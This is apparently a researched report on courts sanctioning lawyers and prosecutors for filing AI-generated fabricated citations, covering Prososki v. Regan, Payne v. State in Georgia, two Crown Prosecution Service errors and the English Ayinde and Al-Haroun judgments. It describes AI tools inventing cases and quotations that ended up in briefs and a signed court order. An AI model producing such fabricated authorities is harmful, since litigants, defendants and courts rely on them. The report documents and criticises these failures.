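
A disciplinary referral can harm a lawyer more than a fine because it puts the lawyer's license at risk. On 20 March 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court rejected Greg Lake's briefs in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal, and referred him to the state's Counsel for Discipline, as Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) reports. The opinion included a chart of 22 problem authorities, according to Legal AI Governance's *Prososki v. Regan* (2026). Some of the false quotations were attributed to Nebraska's own statutes and court rules.

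The court temporarily suspended Lake on 16 April. *Nebraska Supreme Court Suspends Omaha Attorney for AI Hallucinations in Divorce Brief* (Jimenez, 2026) gives a wider count of 57 defective citations out of 63. Lake told the justices in February that he had not used AI, but according to Divorce.law (2026) he later admitted it and called it a "grave error of judgment". Nebraska had another such case on 4 December, *State v. Smith*, in which the lawyer also denied using AI.

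### Ordinary penalties

Most lawyers caught with false citations pay far less than Brigandi or Watkins. Groce writes that the usual result is a warning, a rejected brief or a six-hour training session. The UIC Law Library counted more than 220 federal cases involving AI errors in the first quarter of 2026 and singled out the four in the table above, less than 2% of the total, as noteworthy. Those four show how severe judges are prepared to be, but they are a poor guide to the likely penalty for a lawyer who submits two fake citations and apologizes.

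Later penalties in 2026 were just as uneven. The $3,000 sanctions in Delaware were at the low end. A court in New Mexico imposed a $5,000 penalty for invented witnesses in a murder appeal, although false facts about a killing are arguably worse than a false precedent. The New York award of nearly $39,000 in October came on top of sanctions that had already ended the case.

Courts also made large awards before 2026. In *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, a Florida federal court ordered one lawyer to pay $85,567.75 in fees in 2025. That December, an Illinois court ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and the law firm $49,500 toward the other side's fees in a case against the Chicago Housing Authority. Early 2026 differed in that several courts made comparable awards within weeks of each other, and an appeals court gave the failure of small fines as a reason for larger ones.

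### When the client loses the case

Couvrette's greatest loss was the chance to pursue her claims. Rule 11 protected her from a fine for her lawyer's legal arguments, but Clarke still dismissed the case, relying on evidence that she was a "serial self-represented litigator" who had probably written the briefs with AI herself. *Use of AI-hallucinated cases results in $100K in penalties* (Thiele, 2026) reports that Clarke had also warned the plaintiffs that breaking the local rules could lead to dismissal, and that he used this as an alternative ground.

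The evidence about who wrote the briefs was inconclusive and came from her opponents. Neither she nor Brigandi answered it, and Clarke inferred from this that she had written them. He wrote that their silence "speaks volumes", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Murphy later said that he had come to think so too. If she did write them, she is much more to blame than a client who trusts a lawyer to do the research.

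Other judges have tried to spare clients of that second kind. The Sixth Circuit did not sanction Glenn Whiting because it had no evidence that he took part in the misconduct. Moorer could have dismissed *Heimkes* earlier but did not want to punish Eaton's clients for Eaton's lack of diligence. The Florida court dismissed the four *ByoPlanet* cases without prejudice, which lets a client sue again if the time limit has not run out.

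Some clients lose their case because of what their lawyer filed. WFTV's *Alabama Supreme Court sanctions, fines attorney for AI ‘hallucinations’ in filings* reports that the court dismissed the appeal of Laurie Ibach and Mark Campbell over "grossly deficient" filings by their lawyer, W. Perry Hall. Such clients can sue the lawyer for malpractice, but they need to find and pay another lawyer, and they usually have to prove that they would otherwise have won.

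When a judge lets such a case continue, the other side has to keep paying legal costs. Couvrette's brothers incurred almost $1 million in legal bills over the winery, and Clarke's fee award will cover about a tenth of that if the lawyers pay it.

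## Fabricated citations from prosecutors in Georgia and England

Fee awards and dismissals suit lawsuits between private parties, but they are awkward remedies when a prosecutor files the false citations. Throwing out the state's case could free someone a jury has convicted of murder, and letting it stand could keep someone in prison based on cases that do not exist. The Supreme Court of Georgia faced this problem in the spring of 2026. Later that year, the High Court of England and Wales dealt with two errors in which the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal prosecutions there, cited non-existent cases.

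### Payne v. State

In May 2019 Hannah Payne, then 21, saw a driver, Kenneth Herring, hit another vehicle in Clayton County, south of Atlanta. Prosecutors said she chased him for about a mile against an emergency dispatcher's instructions, blocked his way and shot him. Payne testified that Herring shot himself as they struggled over her gun. In December 2023 a jury convicted her of murder and other crimes. She is serving a life sentence with the possibility of parole, plus 13 years.

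Hannah Payne asked for a new trial on 26 December 2023, according to The Initial Report (2026). Her appeal lawyers argue that her trial lawyer should have told the jury that she was making a citizen's arrest or protecting other motorists. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney with 22 years in practice, wrote the state's reply. The trial judge, Jewel Scott, refused a new trial on 12 September 2025. Leslie had largely prepared the judge's order, as Justice Benjamin Land found in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026). Payne appealed, and the state filed another brief that December.

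The Supreme Court heard the appeal on 18 March 2026. Chief Justice Nels Peterson raised the citations after both sides had finished, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don’t exist* (2026). He told Leslie that Scott's order cited at least five cases that do not exist and at least five more that do not support the point, and that it contained three invented quotations. He asked whether the state had prepared those citations. Leslie said she did not believe so, and added, "I did prepare an order. That order was revised." Peterson pointed out that her first brief opposing a new trial also cited the non-existent cases. She said she was not aware of that and offered to look into it.

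Leslie's draft was revised from 37 pages to 33 before it was signed, but both versions contained the same number of citations, according to Law&Crime's *'Citations to cases that don't exist'*. It is therefore unlikely that anyone in the judge's office added the false ones.

On 20 March the court ordered the state to explain nine citations in Scott's order and to hand over the draft and all communication with the trial court about it. Leslie replied on 27 March with a brief and a sworn affidavit. She admitted that she had used AI software to draft both the proposed order and the briefs opposing a new trial, and that nobody had independently verified the citations. She named twelve more cases from those briefs that the software had supplied and did not support her arguments. She also withdrew nine authorities from the December appeal brief.

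Her list was still incomplete. The justices found a misattributed citation to *Hamm v. State* that she had missed. They also could not find *Bryant v. State*, one of the twelve, which she had described as a case that did not support the point it was cited for. Both citations were in Scott's order, which brings its number of bad citations to at least eleven.

Payne's lawyers thought the state had also left out a record of an apology to the trial court. They had read in a news article that the district attorney, Tasha Mosley, had apologized to that court for what Leslie told the Supreme Court, but the state had produced no record of it. When they asked, Mosley answered that she had apologized but had not discussed the facts of the case, according to *Appellant’s Motion for Direct Supplemental Production* (Fleischman and Steel, 2026). The contact mattered because the trial court might have to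 rule on Payne's motion again. In May the Supreme Court ordered the state to hand over any written communication of that kind without delay.

### The ruling of 5 May 2026

Georgia's Supreme Court has no rule against responsible use of AI, but its Rule 7 requires lawyers to check their filings carefully for truthfulness and accuracy. Land held that Leslie had broken that rule, and the court based the sanctions on it and on the court's inherent authority.

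The Supreme Court admonished, or formally rebuked, Leslie and the Clayton County District Attorney's Office. It also suspended Leslie from practicing before it for six months. Before she can return, she must complete 12 hours of training on ethics, brief writing and the proper use of AI, in addition to the hours required of every Georgia lawyer, and then petition for reinstatement. The court vacated, or cancelled, Scott's order and sent the case back for a new one. The new order may not contain fictitious or misattributed citations, and neither side's lawyers may prepare it.

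The court did not fine anyone. The suspension covers only one court, so it did not by itself stop Leslie from prosecuting cases in the trial courts, though Mosley had written that her office had taken "strict disciplinary action". Land added that the sanctions would not affect any proceedings by the State Bar of Georgia, which disciplines lawyers, or the Judicial Qualifications Commission, which disciplines judges. He did not say whether either body should act. He did not criticize Scott directly, but he urged trial courts to review proposed orders carefully because a lawyer may have used AI to write them.

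Justice Shawn Ellen LaGrua, joined by Justice Verda Colvin, agreed with everything except the rebuke to the district attorney. She accepted that Mosley's name was on the briefs and that Mosley was ultimately responsible for her staff, but reasoned that a district attorney has to be able to trust her assistants, each of whom takes an oath to act ethically. Mosley had also apologized at length, punished Leslie severely and promised new procedures. LaGrua thought this was more than enough and "vehemently" declined to admonish an elected official.

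Land replied that the court had admonished the office, not Mosley personally, because Leslie had filed the documents on the office's behalf. The word "elected" puzzled him. Every district attorney in Georgia is elected, and being elected does not change a lawyer's duties to a court.

That answers only part of the dissent, since Land did not explain why an office that had already apologized and begun to change its rules still needed a rebuke. One possible reason is that the office's policies had not specifically covered AI, as Mosley implied when she wrote in her letter that the office would expand its internet and social media policies "to specifically address" it. In *Rivera*, the federal judge in Alabama held a private firm partly responsible because it could not show how it had enforced its AI policy, whereas Clayton County apparently had no specific policy to enforce.

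The dissenters were arguably harder on Leslie than the majority was. LaGrua wrote that Leslie had violated her duty of candor under Rule 3.3, the professional rule on false statements to a court. The majority made no such finding and relied on Rule 7, which a lawyer can break through carelessness.

### How a proposed order becomes a ruling

Proposed orders save judges time because a lawyer, often the winning side's, drafts the decision and the judge only has to edit and sign it. Leslie emailed her proposed order to the trial court and to a staff attorney there, who acknowledged receiving it.

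When a judge signs a draft written by a lawyer, any fake case in it becomes part of the court's reasons, and the losing side may have to appeal to remove it. In a brief, the same case would be only one side's argument, which the other side could attack and the judge could ignore. Having a lawyer write the draft also removes a chance to catch the mistake, because a judge who already agrees with the result can sign it without reading the cases, which the judge would have to look up to write the reasons personally.

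The defense did not catch the errors either. Andrew Fleischman, who argued Payne's appeal, apologized to the justices and said he sometimes does not read every case his opponents cite. By the time Peterson spoke, the false citations had passed from a brief into a draft order and then into a signed one. A lawyer on each side and a judge had failed to look them up.

A few weeks before Payne's appeal reached him, Peterson had said in his February State of the Judiciary address that the harm from such citations is "relatively minimal so long as judges read the cases that are cited to them", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor admits using AI in filings flagged by chief justice* (2026).

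Georgia judges had already been warned about fabricated citations. On 30 June 2025, about ten weeks before Scott's order, the state's Court of Appeals decided a dispute between a divorced couple. Nimat Shahid wanted to reopen the divorce because her husband had notified her of the case only through a public notice instead of having papers delivered to her. His lawyer, Diana Lynch, cited fictitious cases in response. The trial court put two of them into its order denying Shahid's request, as Freed (2025) explains in *Georgia court confronts lawyers’ apparent use of AI*.

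The fabrications continued on appeal. Legal AI Governance's *Shahid v. Esaam* counts 11 of the 15 citations in Lynch's briefs as fabricated. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the appeals court vacated the order and sent the case back for a new hearing, according to Watkins (2025). Lynch had to pay $2,500, the most the court's rule allowed.

Neither Georgia court asked whether the trial judge would have reached the same result with real cases. That was more generous to the losing side than the California decision about the pet dog, where the loser's own lawyer had written the fake citations into the order. Fleischman had overlooked false citations but had never signed a document containing them, and in Payne's case the court itself raised the problem.

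Unlike Shahid, who got a new hearing, Payne got only the promise of a new written decision on the same motion. Scott can deny the motion again, citing real authorities, and the Supreme Court set no deadline. Fleischman complained that the state's error would keep his client in prison longer, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026). If Payne eventually wins a new trial, the prosecutor's mistake will have delayed it by months or longer, but if she loses, she would have been in prison during that time anyway.

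### Extradition to Romania

The first of the two English errors was in an appeal by Andreea-Maria Tobosaru and Ionut-Andrei Tofan against extradition to Romania to serve short prison sentences. Extradition in such a case requires a sentence of at least four months. The two appellants argued that the court should consider each offence separately, which would put the sentences in dispute below the minimum. The CPS, representing the Romanian courts, relied on *Pilecki v Poland*, in which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, had held that the court should consider the total sentence.

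A CPS document of 3 June 2025 cited several later decisions to show that judges still followed *Pilecki*. Two of them, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*, do not exist. The junior barrister in the case repeated both in a document nine days later. Nobody noticed them when a judge gave permission to appeal that September.

The junior barrister could not find either case and raised the matter with the CPS before the barristers filed their main written argument on 2 February 2026. That argument left out both cases, but the barristers did not tell the court why. The other side's lawyers could not find the cases either and wrote to the CPS the next day. The CPS admitted the error and apologized before the hearing on 10 February.

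*Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (Sweeting, 2026) sets out the fuller explanation that a Chief Crown Prosecutor sent the court on 3 March. The citations had probably come from AI, but the CPS said the critical failing was that a lawyer had not checked the document before filing it. Managers had reviewed 78 other cases the lawyer had handled and found no similar problems. The CPS had reminded its extradition lawyers of their duties and shared the lessons more widely, and it considered the risk of a repeat low.

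The explanation wrongly stated that the CPS's barristers had not noticed the false citations until the other side raised them. Mr Justice Sweeting included this statement in his draft judgment, and the CPS had to correct it in June and apologize again.

Sweeting rejected both appeals on 8 July. He found that the false citations had not affected the argument or his decision, because they had come to light before the hearing. He accepted the apology and the assurance that nobody had meant to mislead the court. But he described the episode in his judgment because the error could have had "serious consequences" in other circumstances. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports no sign that he considered further action under the *Ayinde* guidance on the Hamid jurisdiction, the High Court's power to enforce lawyers' duties to it.

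The review of 78 cases is more than most private firms have reported doing after such an error. It is reasonable evidence that this lawyer did not habitually file false citations, but it could not show whether other CPS lawyers did.

### The decision to prosecute a child

On 21 April 2026, seven weeks after the CPS told the court that the risk was low, another of its lawyers relied on a non-existent case in the written reasons for continuing to prosecute a boy.

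The boy, now 14, is accused of raping his seven-year-old sister when he was 11. The courts call him LYC under an order that forbids publishing anything likely to identify him or his family (MacDonald, 2026, *LYC -v- The Director of Public Prosecutions (anonymity order)*). Police arrested him in April 2024, and the CPS decided in October 2025 to charge him. In February 2026 his solicitors asked for a review of that decision.

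Ravinder Dhillon, a Senior Crown Prosecutor, decided to continue the case and recorded her reasons. A Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The boy, through his mother, then asked the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. The CPS did not send his lawyers Dhillon's written record until 7 October, less than two weeks before the hearing. The record referred three times to *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). Both sides agreed that no such judgment exists.

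Dhillon said in a witness statement that the citation was an error and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real 2009 House of Lords decision on children's criminal responsibility. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles she had attributed to the fabricated case were not in *JTB* either, contradicted CPS guidance and were wrong in law. They asked to add this as a fifth ground of challenge.

Lord Justice Holgate and Mr Justice Wall gave judgment in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin) on 29 October. They called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but asked whether it mattered to the outcome, and wrote, "Our firm answer is no." *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) quotes their reasoning. The boy's barrister had accepted that the real question was whether any principle in the record was legally wrong or contrary to CPS guidance, whatever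 case Dhillon had cited for it. She had also accepted that several of the principles were uncontroversial. The judges had already rejected her criticisms of the others, so they refused to let her add the new ground. They let two other grounds proceed to a full decision, then dismissed the claim. The youth court had listed the boy's trial for 6 November.

The judges did not explain how *R v J* got into the record, mention AI, or announce any action against Dhillon. The case is therefore good evidence that a non-existent authority got through two levels of review inside the CPS, but the judgment is not evidence that a chatbot produced it.

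### What changes when the state is at fault

The Georgia and English courts seem to disagree about whether a false citation matters if the law is otherwise right, partly because the documents were different. Scott's order was a judicial ruling, which has to give an appeals court sound reasons to review, while Dhillon's record was of a prosecutor's decision, and the High Court was checking whether the decision was lawful.

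A good argument for the English approach is that a lawful prosecution does not become unlawful because someone cited the wrong case for a correct principle, and that stopping it would deny a hearing to a child who may be a victim. But stating the law correctly does not show that a lawyer did her job. In the Aberdeen case, Judge Aycock sanctioned Kathryn Williams even though Williams insisted that she had stated the law correctly. The judges in *LYC* decided what the error meant for the boy's claim but did not rule on the prosecutor's conduct.

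Errors like Dhillon's are also harder to discover than errors in a brief, which goes to an opponent who has a reason to attack it. A prosecutor's reasons for continuing a case may stay inside the office, and the boy's lawyers saw the reasons in his case only because he had gone to court. A defendant who does not challenge such a decision in court may never learn that it cited a non-existent case.

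Financial penalties, the main sanction against private lawyers in 2026, are less useful against prosecutors. A fine on a public office comes out of public funds, and a refund of legal fees does not compensate a prisoner for lost time. Dismissal is also hard to justify. Judge Clarke could end Joanne Couvrette's lawsuit because he blamed her for the briefs, but Herring's family had nothing to do with what Leslie filed. The remaining options are public criticism, limits on the individual lawyer and an order to redo the work.

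A prosecutor also appears against many defendants, and most of them will not have their appeals heard by a state's highest court, where several justices and their staff read the citations. Leslie's use of AI came to light in one of the county's best-known murder cases. The Supreme Court required her to account for her filings against Payne, but it did not order a review, like the one the CPS had carried out, of her other cases.

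## The powers of the courts of England and Wales

The judges in *LYC* and in the Romanian extradition appeal announced no action against the prosecutors responsible, although the High Court has strong powers over lawyers who put false citations before it. Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson described those powers on 6 June 2025 in the High Court's *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, a joint judgment on two unrelated cases.

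Both cases involved solicitors, who usually deal with the client and run the case. In the first, a barrister had also drafted the legal argument. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors, and the Bar Standards Board regulates barristers.

### The Hamid jurisdiction

Sharp and Johnson heard the two cases under the Hamid jurisdiction, named after the 2012 decision *R (Hamid) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. It rests on the High Court's inherent power to regulate its own procedures and enforce the duties that lawyers owe it. Courts were protecting their proceedings from misconduct long before *Hamid*, and Sharp cited the 1940 decision *Myers v Elman* to show this.

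A judge who suspects misconduct sends the papers to a colleague known as the Hamid judge, and the case can then go to a Divisional Court, a panel of two or more judges. The lawyers explain themselves in witness statements, each verified by a signed statement of truth. The hearing is about the lawyers' conduct, so it can take place after the client's dispute has ended.

### Ayinde v Haringey

The London Borough of Haringey decided that Frederick Ayinde did not have a priority need for housing, and it did not give him temporary accommodation while it reviewed that decision. He applied for judicial review with the help of Haringey Law Centre, a charity with very little public funding. Its chief executive, the solicitor Victor Amadigwe, supervised the paralegal on the case, Sunnelah Hussain. The law centre instructed Sarah Forey, a pupil barrister, who was in the supervised final stage of her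 training.

Forey drafted and signed the grounds for judicial review. She wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to provide accommodation during a review, but the section says only that a council "may" do so. She supported her claim with five cases that do not exist: *El Gendi*, cited under the number of a business-rates judgment, and four others, supposedly against the councils of Waltham Forest, Ealing, Barnet and Lambeth. A reader who trusted these citations would have believed that judges had made this power a duty.

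On 4 February 2025 the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the cases. Sunnelah Hussain and Amadigwe asked Forey for copies the same day, and Hussain kept asking, but Forey never supplied any. The solicitor wrote again on 18 February, saying that the cases did not exist and that the council would ask for its costs. Forey then drafted a reply, which Amadigwe told Hussain to send after changing "me" and "I" to "we".

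In that reply, sent on 5 March, the law centre called the false citations "cosmetic errors" and denied that it had to explain them to the council. It offered to correct them before a hearing in April, but never did. It also said it hoped the council was not raising the citations "to avoid undertaking really serious legal research".

Two days later the council applied for a wasted costs order, which makes a lawyer personally pay costs that their conduct caused. Mr Justice Ritchie heard the application on 3 April, by which time the council had housed Ayinde. Ritchie recorded Forey's explanation that she kept a box of photocopied cases and a list summarizing them, and had "dragged and dropped" *El Gendi* from the list. He rejected this because the case does not exist, so she could not have photocopied it.

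Ritchie could not tell whether Forey had used AI. He found that she had put the cases in without caring whether they existed, and that she and the law centre had behaved improperly, unreasonably and negligently. He ordered each to pay the council £2,000. He also referred Forey and the solicitors to their regulators and said they should have reported themselves, according to Legal Futures' *Judge condemns lawyers who produced “fake citations” to court*.

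The Divisional Court saw much more evidence than Ritchie had. By then the law centre's internal emails and call notes were no longer confidential, and they showed that Sunnelah Hussain had passed every question to Forey or Amadigwe and done what Amadigwe told her. The judges found that she was not at fault in any way. Ritchie had seen only an email that appeared to be her own work, and the New Law Journal notes that he called her a solicitor in his judgment.

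The new evidence did not help Forey. She now said that she had never kept paper copies and had compiled her list from websites, but her solicitors could find the fake cases online only in Ritchie's judgment and reports about it. She could not produce the list, because she had deleted it on 22 April on the advice of a senior member of her chambers, the group of barristers she practised with. She also disclosed that she had cited non-existent cases in a second matter, which came before a county court judge a week after Ritchie's hearing.

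Forey accepted that she had been negligent and unreasonable but not that she had acted improperly, because she thought the legal principles were sound and other cases supported them. Her side compared the citations to the wrong label on a tin with the right product inside. But the case she said she had meant to cite instead of *El Gendi* was about section 188(1), not section 188(3). Sharp and Johnson wrote that the comparison "entirely misses the point and shows a worrying lack of insight". Unlike the judges in *LYC*, they were judging the lawyer's own conduct, and being right about the legal principle is a weak excuse for that conduct.

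### Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank

Hamad Al-Haroun sued Qatar National Bank and a related company for £89.4 million, alleging that they had breached a financing agreement. The two companies disputed the English court's jurisdiction and asked it to end the claim early. When Mrs Justice Dias gave them more time to file evidence, Al-Haroun applied to cancel the extension. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain of Primus Solicitors, each filed a witness statement that cited many legal authorities.

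Dias refused the application on 9 May 2025 and referred the papers to the Hamid judge. A judicial assistant had checked 45 citations and found that 18 were to cases that do not exist, including one supposedly decided by Dias. Many of the others were to real cases that did not contain the quoted words or support the argument.

Al-Haroun said he had done the research with public AI tools, legal search engines and other online sources, and had trusted the results completely. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, had copied the results into his own statement without checking them. Hussain's barrister conceded at the hearing that this "could not be worse". Sharp and Johnson found it extraordinary that a solicitor had relied on his client for legal research "rather than the other way around".

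Another barrister had seen the documents before the application and advised against making it, apparently without noticing or mentioning the fakes. The judges did not refer him to his regulator. He had not put anything before the court, and there was a dispute about exactly what he had advised.

### Choosing a response

The High Court listed the responses open to a judge, from public criticism to a police investigation.

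| Response | When a court may use it | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Public admonishment | A lawyer has broken a duty to the court | Criticism in a published judgment |
| Wasted costs order | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct has caused unnecessary costs, and an order would be just | The lawyer pays those costs |
| Striking out | The false material is an abuse of the court's process | The party loses all or part of the case |
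| Referral to a regulator | A lawyer has put false citations before the court, with or without AI | Investigation and professional discipline |
| Contempt proceedings | A lawyer may have knowingly tried to deceive the court | Up to two years in prison |
| Referral to the police | There are reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime | For perverting the course of justice, up to life imprisonment |

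In May 2025 Mr Justice Fordham struck out the grounds of appeal of a former solicitor named Bandla, who was appealing against the loss of his licence. Bandla had cited 25 non-existent cases and left them in his documents after the SRA pointed them out. When Fordham asked why he should not strike out the grounds, Bandla answered, much as Forey did, that his points were sound even without the cases.

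The judges expected police referrals to be extremely rare. Perverting the course of justice requires an intention to interfere with it. The judges knew of one barrister who had been imprisoned for 12 months for deliberately arranging for someone else to put a fake authority before a court. That case did not involve AI. The barrister lost his right to practise in 2008.

Seven factors are likely to guide a judge's choice:

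1. the importance of setting and enforcing proper standards
2. how the false material came to be before the court
3. whether the lawyer gave the court and the other parties an immediate, full and truthful explanation
4. any steps the lawyer took to limit the damage
5. the time and money that the other parties and the court spent on the problem
6. the effect on the underlying case
7. the "overriding objective" of English civil procedure, which is to deal with cases justly and at proportionate cost.

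The judges did not rank these factors. Lawyers at the hearing had argued that a public rebuke, the mildest response, was punishment enough and made a referral less necessary. Sharp and Johnson accepted that a rebuke hurts but held that it is unlikely to be sufficient on its own "save in exceptional circumstances". They considered a referral likely to be appropriate even if the lawyer was only careless, because both professions' codes cover carelessness as well as deceit. Barristers must work competently and must not knowingly or recklessly mislead a court. Solicitors must make only properly arguable statements to a court, and they remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf.

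English courts therefore rely more on regulators and costs orders, and less on fines, than American judges do under Rule 11. The High Court's list does not include a fine payable to the court, and the £4,000 that Ritchie ordered went to Haringey. In Colorado, by contrast, Judge Wang fined Lindell's lawyers and decided against a referral. The sums were similar, so the main difference for an English lawyer is that a regulator may still impose the most serious penalty after the court has finished.

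### Contempt of court

Putting false material before a court can be contempt if the lawyer intended the court to treat it as genuine. The lawyer must also have known that the material was false, or have had no honest belief that it was true. Negligence is not enough, so a lawyer who relies on a chatbot without checking its output is not in contempt for that reason alone.

A judge considers first whether a contempt may have been committed, and then whether to start proceedings. Starting them makes little sense if nobody can prove the lawyer's or litigant's state of mind to the criminal standard. In *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet*, another 2025 case, self-represented litigants had relied on a summary of a non-existent Court of Appeal decision, which they said came from their "extensive legal network". Mr Justice Kerr decided "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" against contempt proceedings. He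 thought it unlikely that a judge could be sure they had known the summary was fake.

The judges in *Ayinde* saw two likely explanations for Forey's citations. Either she had deliberately included fake cases, which would be a clear contempt, or she had used AI and untruthfully denied it in a signed witness statement, which would also be contempt. On either explanation, she had met the first-stage threshold.

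A third possibility is that she copied an AI-written summary from a search page without realizing what it was. Her denial would then have been wrong but honest. In a second statement, filed the evening before the hearing, she said that she might have used such summaries. But her lawyers did not directly argue that the fake cases had come from one, and they produced no evidence of it. The judges did not have to rule out this possibility, because at the first stage they only had to decide whether there may have been a contempt.

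If AI did produce the cases, Forey's possible contempt was in denying it, and she would have been in a much safer position had she admitted it. Abid Hussain's filing contained more than three times as many non-existent cases as hers, but he admitted what he had done, and the judges were satisfied that he had not known the citations were false. One of the invented decisions was attributed to Dias, which supported him, because anyone trying to deceive her would have been unlikely to cite a ruling she knew she had not made. His conduct was a "lamentable failure" to check the citations but did not meet the threshold for contempt.

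Even so, the court did not start proceedings against Forey, for five reasons. Contempt proceedings use a summary procedure, which is poorly suited to resolving the factual disputes in her case. They would also have dealt with her alone, although there were questions about the people who had trained and supervised her, signed off her training, given her work and marketed her services. A judge had already criticized her in public, and her regulator was going to investigate her. She was extremely junior, seemed to be working beyond her competence, and had difficulties at home and at work. Finally, the judges' main concern was to make lawyers understand the consequences of unchecked AI research.

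The last reason does not obviously favor leniency, since a prosecution would have made the consequences even clearer. The judges evidently thought the judgment would be a sufficient warning, and they added that their decision was not a precedent. An experienced barrister could not rely on the two reasons about Forey's inexperience and her supervisors, and would take a considerable risk by relying on the others.

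### The referrals

The judges referred Forey to the Bar Standards Board, although Ritchie had already done so and she had reported herself. They wanted the Board to examine both sets of fake cases, whether her explanations were truthful, the deletion of her list and whether it was recoverable, and how she had been supervised. She said that nobody had checked her written work during her second six months of training. Her chambers disputed that her supervision had been inadequate, and the judges left the question to the Board.

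Amadigwe said in his defense that the law centre relied on specialist barristers and had never checked their citations. Until Ritchie's hearing, he had thought the problem was minor errors in the references. The judges had no reason to suspect him of deliberately misleading anyone, but the council's letter had been clear and his response to it was inadequate. They referred him to the SRA and asked it to consider that response and whether he had made sure Forey was competent to do the work. They acknowledged that the law centre was an overstretched charity serving vulnerable people, but legal aid had paid for both a solicitor and a barrister in this case.

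Abid Hussain had reported himself to the SRA and stopped doing court work. The judges referred him anyway.

### The warning to heads of chambers and managing partners

Sharp and Johnson also wrote that heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators must now take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that every lawyer understands their duties when using AI. The profession can expect the court to ask at future Hamid hearings whether those leaders have done so. Haringey Law Centre would probably have found that question uncomfortable, because it began requiring checks of barristers' citations only after the case. A firm like Sullivan & Cromwell could point to its written policies and compulsory training, but would have to explain why its lawyers did not follow them.

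Lawyers had already received plenty of advice. In October 2023 the Bar Standards Board published a blog post about *Mata*, and the SRA warned about hallucinations the following month. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, issued guidance in January 2024 stating that even inadvertently misleading a court could be grossly negligent. Judges have had their own guidance since December 2023. The court concluded from the two Hamid cases that guidance "on its own is insufficient", and it asked the Bar Council, the Law Society (which represents solicitors) and the Council of the Inns of Court to consider urgently what else to do.

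In *Zzaman*, a tax tribunal had suggested that people could reduce the danger by telling an AI tool not to answer if it was unsure and by asking it about weaknesses in their case. Sharp and Johnson did not think this would materially reduce the risk. The birthday test by Kalai and colleagues, in which a model guessed despite such an instruction, supports their view. The judges called checking the output the critical safeguard.

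Judges' own summaries also need checking. The appendix to the judgment, which surveys similar cases at home and abroad, states that the judge in *Mata* fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 each, but Judge Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on all three.

The professional bodies responded partly with more guidance. The Bar Council updated its advice in November 2025, according to Law360's *Bar Council Flags AI Pitfalls After High Court Rebuke* (2025). The SRA issued a warning notice to solicitors in August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026). Legal Futures' *SRA warns profession over AI misuse amidst investigations* quotes the SRA's reminder that using AI "does not diminish or transfer your professional responsibilities", a point the High Court had made 14 months earlier.

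### What the regulators have decided

By late November 2026, almost 18 months after the judgment, the main public records contained no disciplinary decision on Forey, Amadigwe or Abid Hussain.

BTAS (2026), the service that runs disciplinary tribunals for barristers, does not list Forey among its outcomes from November 2025 to April 2026. Its summer and autumn lists do not include her either, and on 27 November its calendar showed no hearing in her case. Her regulator, the Bar Standards Board, may still have made a decision, because it can also settle complaints by consent, without a tribunal hearing. It recorded two fines of about £2,500 on that basis in the summer and early autumn of 2026.

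Serious cases against solicitors go to a separate body, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal. In a 2026 decision, the tribunal said it was dealing with a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings for the first time, so it had not tried Amadigwe or Abid Hussain over their citations before then (Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, 2026). Abhishek Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer, had used false AI-generated citations in his defense to another disciplinary charge. The tribunal struck him off and would have done so for the citations alone, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*. Nobody had accused him of dishonesty over the citations. The decision is a warning to other lawyers, but it is a poor guide to what will happen to the two solicitors, because Kumar also had a criminal conviction for employing someone who had no right to work.

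In July 2026 Kingsley Napley (2026), the law firm that had acted for Amadigwe and the law centre, still said only that the *Al-Haroun* solicitor had been referred to the SRA. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, and the Law Gazette reports that some investigations were continuing. These reports are a tiny part of the SRA's work. It had 1,844 investigations open in 2026, and its assessment team received an average of 1,493 misconduct reports a month in the winter of 2025–26, up from 942 two years earlier.

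That backlog may help explain the wait, though the SRA has not given a reason. So far, the only known financial penalties from the two cases are the £2,000 orders that Ritchie made before the Divisional Court became involved.

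## What courts in England and Wales decided after June 2025

While the regulators considered the *Ayinde* referrals, other judges began applying the judgment and its seven factors to new cases. In most of these cases, someone other than the lawyer in charge had produced the false citation, so the judges had to decide whether to hold the author, the supervisor or the firm responsible.

### The case that Google's AI could describe

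The Immigration and Asylum Chamber of the Upper Tribunal has the same Hamid jurisdiction as the High Court. In November 2025 three of its judges decided two cases together in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). "UK" refers to the anonymous appellant in the first case, not the country.

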